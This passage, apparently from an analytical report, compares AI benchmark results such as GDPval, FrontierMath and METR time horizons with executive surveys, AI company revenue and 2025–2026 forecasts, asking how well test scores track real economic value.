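| 47% | 52 minutes | 14% shorter |
| 70.9% | 37 minutes | 38% shorter |

The top and bottom rates are the best scores on the Remote Labor Index and GDPval. They are used here as if any work that lost to the professional's were useless. This understates the value of AI's work, since an employee can often fix a second-best spreadsheet in a few minutes. But the scores also overstate that value in another way, because real requests are vaguer than GDPval's and someone has to notice when the work is bad.

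Even the 38% saving on these tasks is a small saving for the whole firm. If such tasks fill a fifth of working hours and staff use AI for a quarter of them, the firm saves 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.38, or about 2% of its hours. With the best model of September 2025 it would have saved 0.7%, and few executives would notice either saving.

The survey is consistent with AI having matched professionals on most GDPval tasks, but it gives reason to doubt that AI could already do 70% of these professionals' work. If AI could have done that much, and firms had given it the work, many more executives would have noticed. The best score on the Remote Labor Index was still in single figures that winter, which also supports the more cautious interpretation.

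In this example AI wastes time below a success rate of one third and saves it above that. A steady improvement in capability can therefore turn a useless tool into a useful one within a few months. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. They found that AI mostly improves continuously and across many tasks at once, with little sign of abrupt jumps in narrow areas. Company figures could still jump if many tasks crossed the break-even point at about the same time, or stay flat for years while AI improved but remained below that point.

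The disagreement would be harder to explain away if it persisted. Executives who answer in the winter of 2027–28 will be describing a period that includes all the models of 2026. If firms that use those models heavily for reports and spreadsheets still notice no effect, the most likely explanation will be that GDPval measures something of little value to them.

### How forecasts of the signals turned out

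Forecasters have also predicted many of these figures. Converting their errors into time gives another way to compare the figures, because it puts dollars and percentages on the same scale. In October 2026 Todd scored forecasts from the previous 18 months, including his own. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most.

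| Figure | Forecast | Result | How early |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 | At least 5 months |
| FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 | Over 3 years |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 | Over a year |
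| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | None by now (most forecasters) | None | Not early |

Todd's benchmark forecasts were the least accurate. They covered a period in which progress sped up, and Todd, unsure whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, often guessed halfway between it and the old one. Forecasters in a survey about 2025 did much better over a shorter period. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI. Their main miss was a cybersecurity test, where the median was 20 points too low.

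Forecasts of the time horizon were also too low, but by less. In January, Cotra guessed that the longest 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Less than two months later, METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours. The working week reported in November would be about 40 hours, though METR measured it on different tasks.

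FrontierMath proved a better guide to AI's ability to do new mathematics than Todd expected. Its problems have known answers, and Todd thought there might be a wide gap between solving them and having a new idea. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, the same month that the best FrontierMath score reached 94%. Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of other open problems by October. High test scores in mathematics therefore came with the ability to solve open problems, but the Remote Labor Index gives no reason to expect the same of freelance design.

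The revenue forecast was also too low, so AI wasn't improving only on tests of skills nobody would pay for. But revenue can beat a forecast because models are better than expected or because companies adopt them sooner, and Todd's scoring can't separate the two. Capability and revenue may be only loosely connected, since Todd was far too cautious about mathematics but may prove too optimistic about revenue. Todd's median prediction for the leading AI companies was $225 billion by the end of 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic together were at about $151 billion in November.

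Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment. Their accuracy is weak evidence about how capable AI is, because a forecaster who expected either weak AI or slow adoption would have made the same prediction.

Counting the misses also overstates the evidence, because the same few models drove the results for mathematics, programming, time horizons and revenue. One mistake about the pace of progress could have produced all of them. Revenue might look more predictable than FrontierMath partly because the table compares superforecasters' guesses about one with Todd's about the other.

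The order in which the figures moved is better evidence of whether they track capability than forecast errors, which show how surprised people were. In December 2025 METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart, with a horizon of about five hours, the longest it had measured. Anthropic's quarterly revenue then rose from about $2 billion at the end of 2025 to $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Executives surveyed that winter had noticed almost no effect from AI, and the Bank of England did not report a small rise in AI's effect on productivity until November. We would expect this order if test results improve first, then AI companies' sales, then ordinary firms' results. However, this is only one episode, and METR's horizon had also been rising in earlier years, when revenue grew more slowly.
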